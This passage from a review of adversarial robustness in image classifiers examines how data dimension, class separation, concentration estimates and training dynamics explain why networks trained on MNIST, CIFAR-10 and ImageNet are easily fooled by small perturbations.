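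Networks trained on larger digits without any defence were much less robust than the network trained on the original digits. After adversarial training, however, the perturbation that the networks tolerated doubled when the images grew from 28 × 28 to 56 × 56 pixels and doubled again at 112 × 112, as the theorem predicts for the best classifiers. The undefended networks' extra fragility therefore came from their training, not from an unavoidable limit.

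Shafahi and colleagues then compared 56 × 56 MNIST, which has 3,136 coordinates, with CIFAR-10, which has 3,072. Both datasets have ten classes, but the CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. The group attributes at least part of the difference to a lower U for CIFAR-10, whose neighbouring pixels are less alike and whose images appear to lie near more complex, higher-dimensional manifolds.

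The comparison is good evidence that the number of coordinates alone does not determine robustness, but weaker evidence about U, which the group did not measure. MNIST digits are also nearly black and white, and their classes may be farther apart. Either property could make them easier to defend.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider the enlarged digits too simple to settle how resolution affects real images, since copying pixels adds no detail. They instead shrank high-resolution photographs to several smaller sizes, so that the larger versions contained real additional detail. As the resolution increased, each class occupied an exponentially smaller share of the cube, which weakens the theoretical guarantee, yet attacks needed less distortion to reach the same success rate. The cube bound cannot explain this trend, and the researchers leave open whether it comes from the data distribution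 or the network design.

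## Measuring how exposed benchmark datasets are

Several groups have estimated the maximum robustness of a classifier directly from datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, because neither the number of pixels nor the density bound determines it for photographs. Most of these estimates are far higher than the robustness of trained networks, but some apply only to the images in the dataset, not to all images of the same kind.

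### Searching for the error region that expands least

Under the error-region definition, a classifier's robust error is the probability of the ε-expansion of the set it mislabels. The lowest robust error possible at an error rate of at least α, written h(α, ε), is therefore the smallest probability that the ε-expansion of a set with probability at least α can have. This is a version of the concentration function that uses α as the minimum probability of the set instead of 1/2.

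Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, estimated h in four steps:

1. Fix α and ε. They set α to 1% for MNIST and 5% for CIFAR-10, roughly the error rates of the best classifiers.
2. Choose a family of simple sets. For ℓ∞ they used everything outside a limited number of boxes, and for ℓ2 a limited number of balls.
3. Search the family for a set that contains at least a share α of the training images and whose ε-expansion contains as few of them as possible.
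4. Count the test images in the set and in its expansion.

For ℓ∞, they put the boxes around dense clusters of images and treated the sparse remainder as the error region. If the error region included part of a dense cluster, expanding the region would soon take in the rest of that cluster.

The last step works only if the sets are simple. With enough tiny balls, one could enclose 5% of the training images individually. The expanded balls would contain few other training images, but the original balls would contain almost no test images, so the result would not generalize to new data. The group had a similar problem when it defined the sets with neural networks.

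*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) reports much lower values, obtained with a simpler family of sets, half-spaces. A half-space contains every image whose weighted sum of pixel values falls below some threshold, and its expansion is a half-space with a higher threshold. An ℓ∞ attacker can change the weighted sum by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, so the best weights make the weighted sum vary a lot across photographs relative to that total.

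For example, an attacker with ε = 8/255 can change a photograph's average brightness by at most 0.031. If average brightness were normally distributed across photographs with a standard deviation of 0.12, expanding the darkest 5% by this amount would cover 8.3% of photographs. Prescott and colleagues found better pixel weights than the equal ones used in an average by starting from the principal components and raising their entries to various powers.

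The table shows the share of test images in the smallest expansion that each method found.

| Dataset | Error rate α | ε in ℓ∞ | Boxes | Half-spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1% | 0.1 | 3.64% | 1.35% |
| | | 0.3 | 7.24% | 1.75% |
| | | 0.4 | 9.92% | 1.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 2/255 | 8.13% | 5.28% |
| | | 8/255 | 18.13% | 6.28% |
| | | 16/255 | 28.83% | 7.34% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5% | 0.3 | 17.46% | 8.01% |
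| SVHN | 5% | 0.01 | 10.17% | 5.56% |

For ℓ2 attacks, the balls already gave low values. On CIFAR-10, expanding a region by ε = 0.49 raised its share of the test images from 5.14% to only 5.83%.

### An upper limit on the unavoidable error

Each expansion in the table is an upper estimate of h. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the lowest possible robust error is at most about 6.3%, apart from sampling error, and it cannot be below 5% because expanding a set never removes points. Some classifier with an error rate of about 5% could therefore be robust on almost 94% of photographs. Such a search can show that robustness is possible but not that fragility is unavoidable, because a set outside the family searched may expand less.

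The MNIST results show the danger of reading the estimate the other way. At ε = 0.3, a network trained by Madry and colleagues had a robust error of 10.7%. Mahloujifar and colleagues found a region with 8.3% at a similar error rate and inferred that the network was close to the limit. The half-space with 1.75% shows there was much more room for improvement.

The half-space method also performed well on data with a known answer. When a region containing half of standard Gaussian data in 784 dimensions is expanded by one standard deviation in ℓ∞ distance, the least it can cover is 84.13% of the data. Prescott and colleagues found a half-space whose expansion covered 84.18%, while every region the box method found expanded to cover all the data.

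They concluded that concentration of measure is not an important cause of the fragility of existing classifiers on these datasets. The evidence is strong, but it shows only that a suitable classifier exists. That classifier gives the correct label everywhere except in the half-space, so building it would require knowing all those labels in advance.

The estimates also do not account for the distance between classes. Since a perfect classifier has no adversarial examples under the error-region definition, a low h does not show that the classes are far enough apart that a perturbation would leave the label unchanged.

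### Requiring the errors to fall on ambiguous images

The region that expands least may be an unlikely place for errors. If the data form two Gaussian clouds, this region can lie on the far side of one cloud, where classification is easiest. Real classifiers tend to make mistakes near the boundary between the clouds. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) therefore considers only error regions that contain enough ambiguous images.

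They measured ambiguity with CIFAR-10H, a collection of labels that many people gave to the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The label uncertainty of an image is

1 − (share of people choosing the official label) + (largest share choosing any other label).

If 70% of people choose the official label "cat" and 20% choose "dog", the uncertainty is 0.5. A value of 1 means another label is as popular as the official one, and the maximum of 2 means everyone chose the same other label. More than 80% of the images scored below 0.1. The images misclassified by leading robust models had an average uncertainty between 0.17 and 0.23, at least about twice the average for all images.

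Zhang and Evans then repeated the search, requiring the region's average uncertainty to be at least 0.17. For classifiers with an error rate of at least 8%, they estimated a maximum robust accuracy of about 82% at 8/255, compared with 90% without this requirement. The best model at the time had 66%.

The true limit under this condition may be higher than 82%, because the search can miss better regions. The search also went back to using boxes, which had performed much worse than half-spaces, so part of the drop from 90% to 82% may come from the search method. The threshold of 0.17 is based on the mistakes of existing models, so the limit does not apply to a classifier that makes different kinds of mistakes.

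A second experiment suggests that the most ambiguous images account for little of the fragility. Excluding the 2% of images that people found most ambiguous (those with an uncertainty above 0.7) raised one robust model's robust accuracy from 59.5% to 60.4%. Excluding any other 2% could have raised it to at most 60.7%.

### Limits from a generator for each class

A generator makes it possible to derive an upper bound on the robustness of any classifier. Fawzi and colleagues had derived such a bound using a single smooth generator for all classes. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses a separate generator for each class, which allows gaps between classes.

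If a classifier mislabels a share α of every class, and no generator stretches distances by more than a factor of L, Gaussian isoperimetry in the latent space implies a robust error of at least about

Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/L).

For example, α = 15%, L = 14.5 and an ℓ2 perturbation of 2 give Φ(−1.04 + 0.14), or about 18%, so no such classifier can be robust on more than about 82% of the generated images.

The group estimated L by sampling, then trained networks on generated images so that the networks and the limits would be based on the same data. One dataset contained digits, and the other, ImageNet10, contained pictures from ten ImageNet classes reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. The table compares the limits with the networks' best robust accuracy.

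| Generated dataset | ε in ℓ2 | Limit for any classifier | Best trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| | 2 | 97.8% | 83.5% |
| | 3 | 97.2% | 58.9% |
| ImageNet10 | 1 | 83.5% | 68.5% |
| | 2 | 81.8% | 49.1% |
| | 3 | 80.0% | 27.8% |

The limits assume an error rate of at least 1.5% in each digit class and 15% in each ImageNet10 class. Even without an attack, these rates limit accuracy to 98.5% and 85%, so the attack causes little extra loss. The sampling method underestimates L, which makes the calculated limits too low. Correcting this would widen the gap between the limits and the trained networks' results. The limits apply to generated images, so the limit for real photographs could be lower.

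A high limit does not guarantee that any classifier reaches it, so Zhang and colleagues also attacked the networks with images that the generators could produce. The networks withstood these on-manifold attacks much better than unrestricted ones, and came closer to the limit. In principle, one could correct all of a network's errors off the manifold, so its on-manifold robustness shows what some classifier could achieve. This evidence is weaker than a proof because the attacks may have missed some on-manifold adversarial examples.

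### Distances between classes

Class separation addresses the question the concentration estimates leave open. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured this separation as the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. The table shows the smallest distances, the usual attack size ε and the best robust accuracy in their experiments. Restricted ImageNet contains only some of the ImageNet classes.

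| Dataset | ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Best robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 52.3% |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 63.2% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 82.3% |

All the distances exceed 2ε, so no attacked image can be within ε of two training images with different labels. The group excluded a few exceptions, including identical images with different labels and some very noisy images. In SVHN, it had to remove three of the 73,257 training images.

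From this they argued that an accurate and robust classifier exists. They proved that if any two points of different classes are at least 2r apart, labelling each input by its closest class withstands any perturbation smaller than r. This is a simple case of the result by Pal and colleagues on separated classes. If the measured CIFAR-10 distances held for every possible photograph of the ten classes, r would be 0.106, more than three times the usual ε.

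But a finite sample can be well separated even when the classes overlap completely. Suppose we fill 50,000 images of CIFAR-10's size with random pixel values and label them at random. The closest two images with different labels would be about 0.92 apart in ℓ∞, because two random images almost always differ greatly in at least one of their 3,072 coordinates. By this measure the random images are better separated than the MNIST digits, yet no classifier could label new ones better than chance. Comparing test images with training images would not reveal the overlap either.

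This difficulty remains even when the intrinsic dimension is low. If two classes overlap on a k-dimensional set, the distance between their closest samples shrinks only in proportion to N^(−2/k), where N is the number of samples. For k = 26, reducing the distance from 0.212 to 2ε would take about eight million times as many images.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns the full classes, while they measured only samples. They argue that if very similar images from different classes exist, they are too rare to appear in the test sets. A robust and accurate classifier therefore exists for those test sets, but extending the claim to new photographs requires assuming that the sample represents the whole distribution. This assumption is plausible because people can label photographs consistently, whereas the labels of random images would be meaningless to them.

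The rule in the proof also requires knowing every point of each class. With only training images, it becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier, whose success depends on the distances to both the correct class and the other classes. If a test image is 0.22 from the nearest training image of another class and 0.25 from the nearest one of its own class, the classifier mislabels it even without an attack. If the nearest image of its own class is 0.20 away, the prediction is correct, but the guarantee covers only perturbations smaller than half the difference, or 0.01.

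Separation alone also does not explain why some datasets are harder than others. The smallest distance between classes is about seven times the usual ε on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the best robust accuracy was 99% on MNIST and 52% on CIFAR-10. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise describes the difficulty as learning robust classifiers that generalize well.

### Counting conflicts with optimal transport

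Two images from different classes conflict if an attacker can turn both into the same altered image. A classifier must give that altered image one label, so it fails on at least one of the originals. When a dataset contains such conflicts, one can calculate the lowest robust error on it exactly, as *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) did for two classes.

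Suppose a dataset contains 100 cats and 100 dogs, and at most 30 conflicting cat–dog pairs can be formed without using an image twice. Every classifier then fails on at least 30 of the 200 images, a robust error of 15%, and some classifier achieves exactly this. Optimal transport extends the calculation to continuous distributions. It matches the two classes so that the share of matched pairs that don't conflict is as small as possible. If that share is C and the classes are equally common, the lowest possible robust error is (1 − C)/2. In the example, C is 0.7.

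With more than two classes, images from three or more different classes can sometimes be altered into the same image. In *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) therefore recorded every group of images from different classes that can become the same altered image. Suppose three images from different classes are equally likely. If each pair can become the same altered image but all three cannot, a classifier that chooses at random between the two possible labels is right half of the time. If all three can, the best possible accuracy falls to one third. Dai and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks fell much further short of the optimum with several classes than with two.

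These calculations give a valid lower bound on the robust error for the images in the dataset. For CIFAR-10, the bound is zero until ε reaches about 0.106 in ℓ∞, because no two training images with different labels conflict before then. For the random images above, it would stay at zero until ε reached about 0.46, although every classifier is wrong on most new random images even without an attack. The bound for a sample therefore tends to be lower than the bound for the whole distribution. Bounding the error on the distribution requires assumptions about its shape. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020), for instance, derives explicit bounds from the high-dimensional geometry of each class.

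Bhagoji and colleagues compared their limits with the performance of robustly trained networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The gap grew as they allowed larger perturbations, especially on CIFAR-10.

### How much the data can explain

The best CIFAR-10 model that Zhang and Evans found in 2021 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, had a robust accuracy of 66% at ε = 8/255. Their estimates divide the remaining 34 percentage points as follows.

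| Contribution | Loss in percentage points | Robust accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on unaltered images | 8 | 92% |
| Smallest expansion of those errors | 2 | 90% |
| Requiring errors to fall on ambiguous images | 8 | 82% |
| Unexplained by these estimates | 16 | 66% |

The attack lowered this model's accuracy by 26 points, and on these estimates the data account for about 10 of them. The data's true share may be smaller, because a better search could raise the limits of 90% and 82%. It could also be larger if the classes are closer together than the samples suggest.

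Progress on the same dataset provides separate evidence. The network by Madry and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 47% in 2018, and the 2021 model scored 19 points higher on the same test images, so the data did not cause those 19 points of the gap. Any further gain on this test would likewise reduce the part of the gap that the data could explain.

Human accuracy under attack would be a useful check on these limits, but CIFAR-10H does not measure it because the participants labelled unaltered photographs. On average, more than 90% of them chose the official label. If attacks at 8/255 did not reduce that agreement, human accuracy would exceed the estimated limit of 82%.

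## Why trained networks stay fragile on low-dimensional data

The limits estimated for CIFAR-10 leave a large part of the best models' errors under attack unexplained, and networks trained without any defence are far more fragile than those models. If the data do not make this fragility unavoidable, it must come from training. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argue that low-dimensional data contribute to it. A robust classifier can exist for such data, but training on them provides no information about most of the directions in which an attacker can move an input.

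### Directions the training data leave open

Training rewards a network for correctly labeling points on the data manifold. The training set has no examples in the n − k off-manifold directions, so many classifiers fit the data equally well.

A linear classifier shows how the number of these directions matters. Suppose that one class lies at +1 and the other at −1 along the first coordinate, and that all other coordinates are always zero. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate tolerates any ℓ2 perturbation shorter than 1. If every other coordinate is given a weight one tenth as large as the first, the predictions on the data do not change, because these weights multiply zeros. But an attacker can exploit all the added weights at once, so the tolerated perturbation falls to 0.88 with 30 of these coordinates and to 0.18 with 3,071.

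High codimension makes fragility possible but not inevitable, because a network need not have stray weights in the directions the data don't use. Whether trained networks are fragile for this reason depends on how training affects those weights.

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) observed on both synthetic and realistic data that the decision boundary first aligns with the data manifold. It then forms shallow dimples around clusters with different labels, so that each cluster ends up on the correct side. Suppose red and blue points alternate along a line, 1 apart, and the boundary weaves 0.05 above the blue points and 0.05 below the red ones. It classifies every point correctly, but a perturbation of just over 0.05 perpendicular to the line can change the predicted label. Straight cuts halfway between neighbouring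 points would tolerate perturbations of almost 0.5.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell varied the codimension directly by placing the same two concentric circles in spaces of increasing dimension. The circles had radii of 1 and 3, with 1,000 training points on each. The robustness of ordinary networks, averaged over 20 retrainings, fell steadily as the codimension rose.

They also found that most perturbations were nearly perpendicular to the circle, but most random directions in a high-dimensional space are too. The last column below gives the share expected for a random direction.

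| Codimension | Attacks within 10° of perpendicular | Random directions within 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

At codimension 100 and above, the angles are therefore weak evidence about the network. At codimension 1, the attacks clearly tend toward the perpendicular direction, but that is also the shortest way to the other circle. The steady loss of robustness is better evidence than the angles.

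### Training on balls around the data

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell model adversarial training, the usual defence, as a learner that classifies correctly within a fixed distance of every training point and may predict any label elsewhere. They compare this learner with a nearest-neighbour classifier.

Let r be half the class separation, and let δ be the largest distance from any point of a class to the nearest training point of that class. An attacked input is at most ε from its own class's manifold, so it is at most ε + δ from a training point with the right label and at least 2r − ε from every point of another class. The nearest-neighbour classifier is therefore right whenever δ is below 2(r − ε). The ball learner, with balls of radius r, needs ε + δ to be at most r, so δ can be at most r − ε, half the nearest-neighbour bound.

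A factor of two in spacing becomes a large factor in the number of examples. For two parallel flat sheets of dimension k, a distance 2 apart, the ball learner needs

2^k / (1 + ε)^(k/2)

times as many examples as the nearest-neighbour classifier. For k = 2 and ε = 0.5 the factor is 2.7, and for k = 26 it is about 345,000. The codimension does not appear in this formula, so the gap is a cost of intrinsic dimension. Nor does the result make nearest neighbours practical. If the sheets have k = 26 and sides of length 10, a regular grid of training points would need about 10^33 points per sheet for the nearest-neighbour guarantee and 10^38 for the ball learner.

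Codimension enters through volume. If the balls have the same radius ε as the tube around the manifold, the share of the tube that they cover is at most

π^(k/2) · Γ((n − k)/2 + 1)/Γ(n/2 + 1) · N·ε^k/vol(M),

where vol(M) is the k-dimensional volume of the manifold and Γ extends the factorial to fractions. Take two square sheets with sides of length 20, 225 training points on each, and ε = 1. In 502 dimensions the balls cover at most 0.7% of the tube, even though they cover the sheets themselves.

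Almost all of the volume of a high-dimensional tube lies close to its outer surface, where a ball centred on a training point is narrow. At a height of 0.9986, the median for codimension 500, a ball of radius 1 reaches only 0.05 sideways from its training point. Balls of the same radius can cover the whole tube only if some of their centres lie off the sheets, and the number needed grows in proportion to (n − k)^(k/2).

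Networks extrapolate, so a network can still be right in the region its training examples don't cover, even when they cover only a small share of the space. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell therefore trained networks adversarially on these sheets with ε = 1. They still found adversarial examples at smaller ε, and smaller perturbations were enough to fool the networks as the codimension rose. Raising the number of training points from 450 to 1,682 and then to 6,498 helped, but a nearest-neighbour classifier with 450 points was more robust than any of the networks.

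This comparison puts the networks at a disadvantage. The test points are at the centres of the grid squares, as far as possible from the training points. If both sheets have the same grid, as the description implies, the nearest-neighbour boundary is the flat surface halfway between the sheets, which is the best possible boundary.

Results on MNIST were more mixed. At an ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.5, attacks targeting an adversarially trained network reduced its accuracy to zero but left a nearest-neighbour classifier with 78%. A different attack, which moved each digit away from neighbours of its own class and towards those of other classes, fooled the nearest-neighbour classifier but not the network. Many of the resulting digits had begun to look like the wrong class, so the nearest-neighbour classifier was arguably right about some of them.

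### Weights that training never changes

Melamed and colleagues proved that gradient training leaves exactly the kind of stray weights described above, for a simple network on data in a flat k-dimensional subspace. The network has m hidden units and computes

N(x) = Σ uᵢ · max(0, wᵢ·x),

and the sign of N(x) is the predicted label. Each output weight uᵢ is fixed at +1/√m or −1/√m at random. Training changes only the vectors wᵢ, whose coordinates start as independent Gaussian values with variance 1/n.

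1. The gradient of the loss with respect to wᵢ is a weighted sum of training inputs. All training inputs lie in the subspace, so the gradient does too.
2. Every training step therefore moves wᵢ within the subspace. The part of wᵢ perpendicular to it keeps its random initial value, with a squared length of about (n − k)/n.
3. At a data point where a of the m units are active (have a positive input), the off-manifold slope of the output is the sum of the perpendicular parts of those units, each multiplied by its uᵢ. Since the parts are random and independent, their sum has a length of about √(a(n − k)/(mn)).

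The theorem guarantees a slope of at least 1/√2 times this value, with probability at least 1 − e^(−(n − k)/16). The result holds for any number and arrangement of training examples within the subspace.

For n = 3,072, k = 30 and half the units active, the typical slope is 0.70. If the output at a data point is 1 and the slope stays roughly constant, a perturbation of about 1.4 changes the label. An input whose coordinates have a typical size of 1 has length 55, so the perturbation is 2.6% of the input's length.

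The slope depends only weakly on codimension once the codimension is large. Raising the data dimension k from 30 to 216, the number of components that hold 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10, lowers the slope by about 3%. At k = 1,536 the slope is still 0.5. Under this mechanism, it therefore hardly matters whether photographs have 20 or 200 dimensions.

### How far the perturbation theorem reaches

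A steep slope at one point does not guarantee an adversarial example, because the slope changes as units switch on and off. Melamed and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem, which constructs a perturbation explicitly. The perturbation adds up the perpendicular parts of all units that favour the opposite label and subtracts those of all units that favour the current one. Its direction is the same for every input with the same predicted label, and its length is at most

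8√2 · |N(x)| · (m/b) · √(n/(n − k)),

where b is the number of active units that favour the opposite label.

The theorem requires n − k to be at least 32(m − 1)·ln(m²n). With n = 3,072, this allows at most eight hidden units, and only when k is small. With the 150,528 coordinates of an ImageNet picture, the limit is still only about 200 units. The condition keeps the overlap between the units' perpendicular parts small enough that the perturbation pushes each unit in the intended direction. Melamed and colleagues call the condition a technical limitation of their proof and do not remove it. The theorem about the slope does not require it.

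The constants are also large. If a quarter of the units are active and favour the opposite label, the bound is about 45 times the output. For an output of 1, that is most of the length of an input with 3,072 coordinates, the size of a CIFAR-10 image. The theorem therefore guarantees little at that size, although it shows that the perturbation becomes small relative to the input as n grows. For small networks and real image sizes, the argument depends on the slope and on experiments.

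### Smaller initial weights and regularization

The same analysis suggests two remedies, the first of which is to start training with smaller weights. If the initial weights have standard deviation β, the off-manifold slope is at most β·√(2a(n − k)/m), so lowering β reduces it. Lowering β from the usual 1/√n to 1/(n√2) reduces the slope to at most 1/√n. For 3,072 coordinates, this means dividing the initial weights by about 78.

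The other remedy is ℓ2 regularization, which adds a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. With learning rate η, each step multiplies the unused part of every weight vector by 1 − ηλ, and the gradient from the data doesn't change that part. At η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, shrinking the unused parts by a factor of 78 takes about 87,000 steps.

Melamed and colleagues tested smaller initial weights on a three-layer network, using points from a 28-dimensional sphere in 784 dimensions and MNIST digits projected onto 32 principal components. Reducing the first layer's initial weights increased the distance to the decision boundary for both off-manifold and unrestricted attacks. As the mechanism predicts, it had almost no effect on that distance for attacks confined to the data subspace.

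### Offsets between clusters

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, object that this mechanism disappears if training runs to convergence. When a network can separate the data, the trained weights keep growing while the unused parts stay constant, so in the limit the unused parts contribute nothing. Haldar and colleagues accept that real training stops earlier. It may stop much earlier, since Melamed and colleagues estimate that the gradients become negligible once the smallest correct output reaches the order of (ln n)².

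Haldar and colleagues propose a source of fragility that remains after training converges. In their model, the data form k-dimensional clusters, each with its own label and a small random offset in all n coordinates. The offsets differ between clusters, so a network can use them to predict the label, and its off-manifold weights do not vanish. An attacker then imitates the offsets of the other class.

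If the total length of an offset stays fixed while n grows, the ℓ2 perturbation needed levels off at a constant, but the ℓ∞ perturbation shrinks towards zero. This difference is partly due to the norm, because spreading a change of fixed ℓ2 length over more coordinates makes the change in each one smaller. The proof also assumes that the cluster centres are far from the origin and nearly perpendicular to each other. If the constants in that assumption are close to 1, satisfying it would require an intrinsic dimension in the tens of thousands, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem.

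In simulations with k = 100, the ℓ2 perturbation that cut accuracy to 10% fell as n rose. With n fixed at 2,000, it grew as k rose. Smaller initial weights and regularization helped only slightly, unlike in Melamed and colleagues' tests. This difference would be expected if the network has learned to rely on the offsets, which remain predictive whatever the initial weights.

In an experiment on real images, Haldar and colleagues added a constant grey border to MNIST digits, which raises the input dimension n without changing any distance between images. Networks trained on the bordered digits were easier to fool. Because the border is the same in every image, it cannot contain differences between clusters, so this result supports the general claim about redundant coordinates but not the specific role of the offsets.

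They also trained networks to tell dogs from churches in ImageNet photographs of three sizes. From 64 × 64 to 320 × 320 pixels, n rose 25-fold, while the intrinsic dimension estimated by the MLE rose only from 21 to 23. Accuracy stayed at about 99%, but an ℓ∞ attack of a given size did more damage on larger photographs.

### Why removing dimensions does not bring robustness

Removing redundant coordinates from the data does not make networks robust in practice, although it should if those coordinates cause the fragility. Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, cite two earlier studies in which reducing the data with principal component analysis failed to make networks more robust, and offer an explanation.

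They distinguish between directions of high and low variance instead of dividing directions sharply into used and unused. Suppose a classifier has to separate birds from insects. Wing length varies a lot and is enough to classify most of the animals, but the largest insects overlap with the smallest birds. The presence of a beak varies much less and is enough to classify the rest. A robust classifier should rely heavily on the beak.

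Gradient descent is slow to position the decision boundary well in weak directions, where the data vary little. The curvature of the loss along a direction is roughly proportional to the data's variance along it. The step size has to be small enough for the most curved direction, so progress along a weak direction is slower by about the ratio of the variances. In the earlier estimate for CIFAR-10, the 216 strongest directions have a typical standard deviation of 0.92 and the others 0.06, so the ratio of variances is about 250. A network can therefore reach high accuracy long before the boundary is well placed in the weak directions. Discarding the weakest directions does not solve this, because the rest still differ in variance.

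In Melamed and colleagues' network, the off-manifold weights are too large because training never reduces them, whereas in the bird example, the weight on the beak is too small because training has not yet built it up. Regularization should help in the first case but could hurt in the second.

Haldar and colleagues proved the slow convergence for logistic regression and two-layer linear networks. They also report that much longer training, or second-order methods that rescale each direction by its curvature, greatly improved the robustness of networks trained only on unaltered data. Batch normalization, a common layer that rescales a network's internal values, reduced this improvement. If these results hold for large image models, some of the fragility that people attribute to high dimension results from incomplete optimization.

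### Larger photographs

The broadest experiment on input size is the 2026 study by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, who trained 192 networks on pictures of 64 to 400 pixels a side. They tried each of four network designs with no defence, with adversarial training, with JPEG compression and with denoising. The three tasks were recognizing vegetable seeds, recognizing dishes of food, and identifying which of ten image generators had produced a picture.

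For the most robust network at each image size, the mean squared change per coordinate at which 90% of attacks succeed fell about sixfold from the smallest to the largest food images, and over twentyfold for generated images. The total ℓ2 perturbation, calculated from the published figures, changes less consistently with image size. The table gives this total for one architecture, ResNet-50.

| Task and training | ℓ2 at 64 pixels | ℓ2 at 400 pixels |
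|---|---|---|
| Food, no defence | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| Food, adversarial training | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Generated pictures, no defence | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Generated pictures, adversarial training | 0.80 | 0.32 |

The larger images have 39 times as many coordinates, so distances between them are about 6.2 times as long. On food images, the tolerated perturbation grew by a smaller factor. On generated images it shrank, perhaps because the traces that identify a generator are faint. The larger images are therefore easier to attack relative to their size, but only sometimes in absolute terms.

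One of the designs resizes every picture to 224 × 224 pixels before passing it to CLIP, a fixed, pretrained image encoder, so the encoder always has the same number of inputs. The attacker, however, controls 12,288 numbers in a small picture and 480,000 in a large one. Without any defence, the squared change per coordinate that this design tolerated on pictures of food still fell more than sixfold from the small pictures to the large ones. The attacker's extra freedom may therefore matter even when the network does not grow. But larger pictures also contain finer detail, which the classifier may learn to use.

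### Attacks that stay on the manifold

The codimension argument cannot be the whole explanation, because attacks also succeed without leaving the manifold. Gilmer's group found on-manifold errors with data from concentric spheres, where they knew the manifold exactly. For natural data, Salvatore and colleagues cite *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019), which also found adversarial examples on the manifold. Xiao and others (2022) used a generative model to learn the manifold and construct attacks along it.

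Measurements by Fawzi and colleagues indicate that both on-manifold and off-manifold attacks contribute to this fragility. Off-manifold directions made their ordinary CIFAR-10 network about 30 times easier to attack, but even a network with no off-manifold errors would have been 17 times less robust than the limit for any classifier.

*A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this division. It splits the robust error into ordinary error, an in-manifold part, a normal part (from perturbations perpendicular to the manifold) and a part that depends on nearest neighbours. The in-manifold and normal parts are not enough on their own, because an attacker can move along the manifold and away from it at the same time.

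On-manifold errors also need a different remedy. They are mistakes on inputs the data distribution could have produced, so more or better training data should reduce them. Melamed and colleagues' experiment showed that shrinking unused weights does not reduce them.

### The regions that networks assign to a class

In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues studied the dimension of a classifier's regions rather than that of the data. The region for a class contains all inputs to which a network gives that class a probability above 90%. To sample a region, they started from an image of random noise, changed it step by step to raise the probability of the class, and stopped when it passed 90%. They then estimated the dimension of the resulting set of images with the participation ratio and TwoNN.

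| CIFAR-10 | Participation ratio | TwoNN |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images of one class | about 10 | 20 to 24 |
| Region of an undefended network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Region of the most robust networks | about 250 | about 150 |

Their work opens by comparing 3,060 with 20, which mixes the two measures, but the gap is still very wide on either measure alone. For ImageNet, the regions of an ordinary network had a participation ratio above 130,000 out of 150,528. CLIP gave similarly high values for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters.

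Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness, lower-dimensional regions went with higher robust accuracy and lay farther from random noise. In the most robust networks, samples from a few of the lowest-dimensional classes looked like horses, dogs or deer, while samples from the other networks looked like noise.

Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the excessive dimension of these regions causes adversarial examples, because a region that fills nearly all of the space is close to every image. They support this with a model in which the region is an ellipsoid placed at random in the cube. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises from low to full, the expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 to about 50. But a squared distance of 50 is an ℓ2 distance of about 7, far more than the usual ε of 0.5, so the model reproduces the direction of the effect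 but not its size.

There are reasons to doubt that dimension is the cause. A network's output changes continuously with its input, so any region of this kind has positive volume and, strictly, the full dimension of 3,072. The same is true of a perfectly robust classifier, whose regions must contain a tube around the data. The participation ratio measures how widely the samples spread, which depends on where the sampling starts. Random noise has a ratio close to n. If a tiny change is enough to make a fragile network classify noise images as cats, the changed images are still essentially noise, so their ratio stays close to n. If the sampling had started from photographs and changed them equally little, the ratio would have stayed close to that of photographs.

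Part of the correlation therefore comes from the method itself. A robust network forces the search to move further from the noise, and in a direction that looks more like an image, which lowers the measured dimension. In that case, robustness would produce the low dimension rather than result from it. Adversarial training could also produce both. Separating these possibilities would require training networks to have regions of lower dimension, without using adversarial examples, and then attacking them. None of the 18 networks was trained to reduce this dimension.
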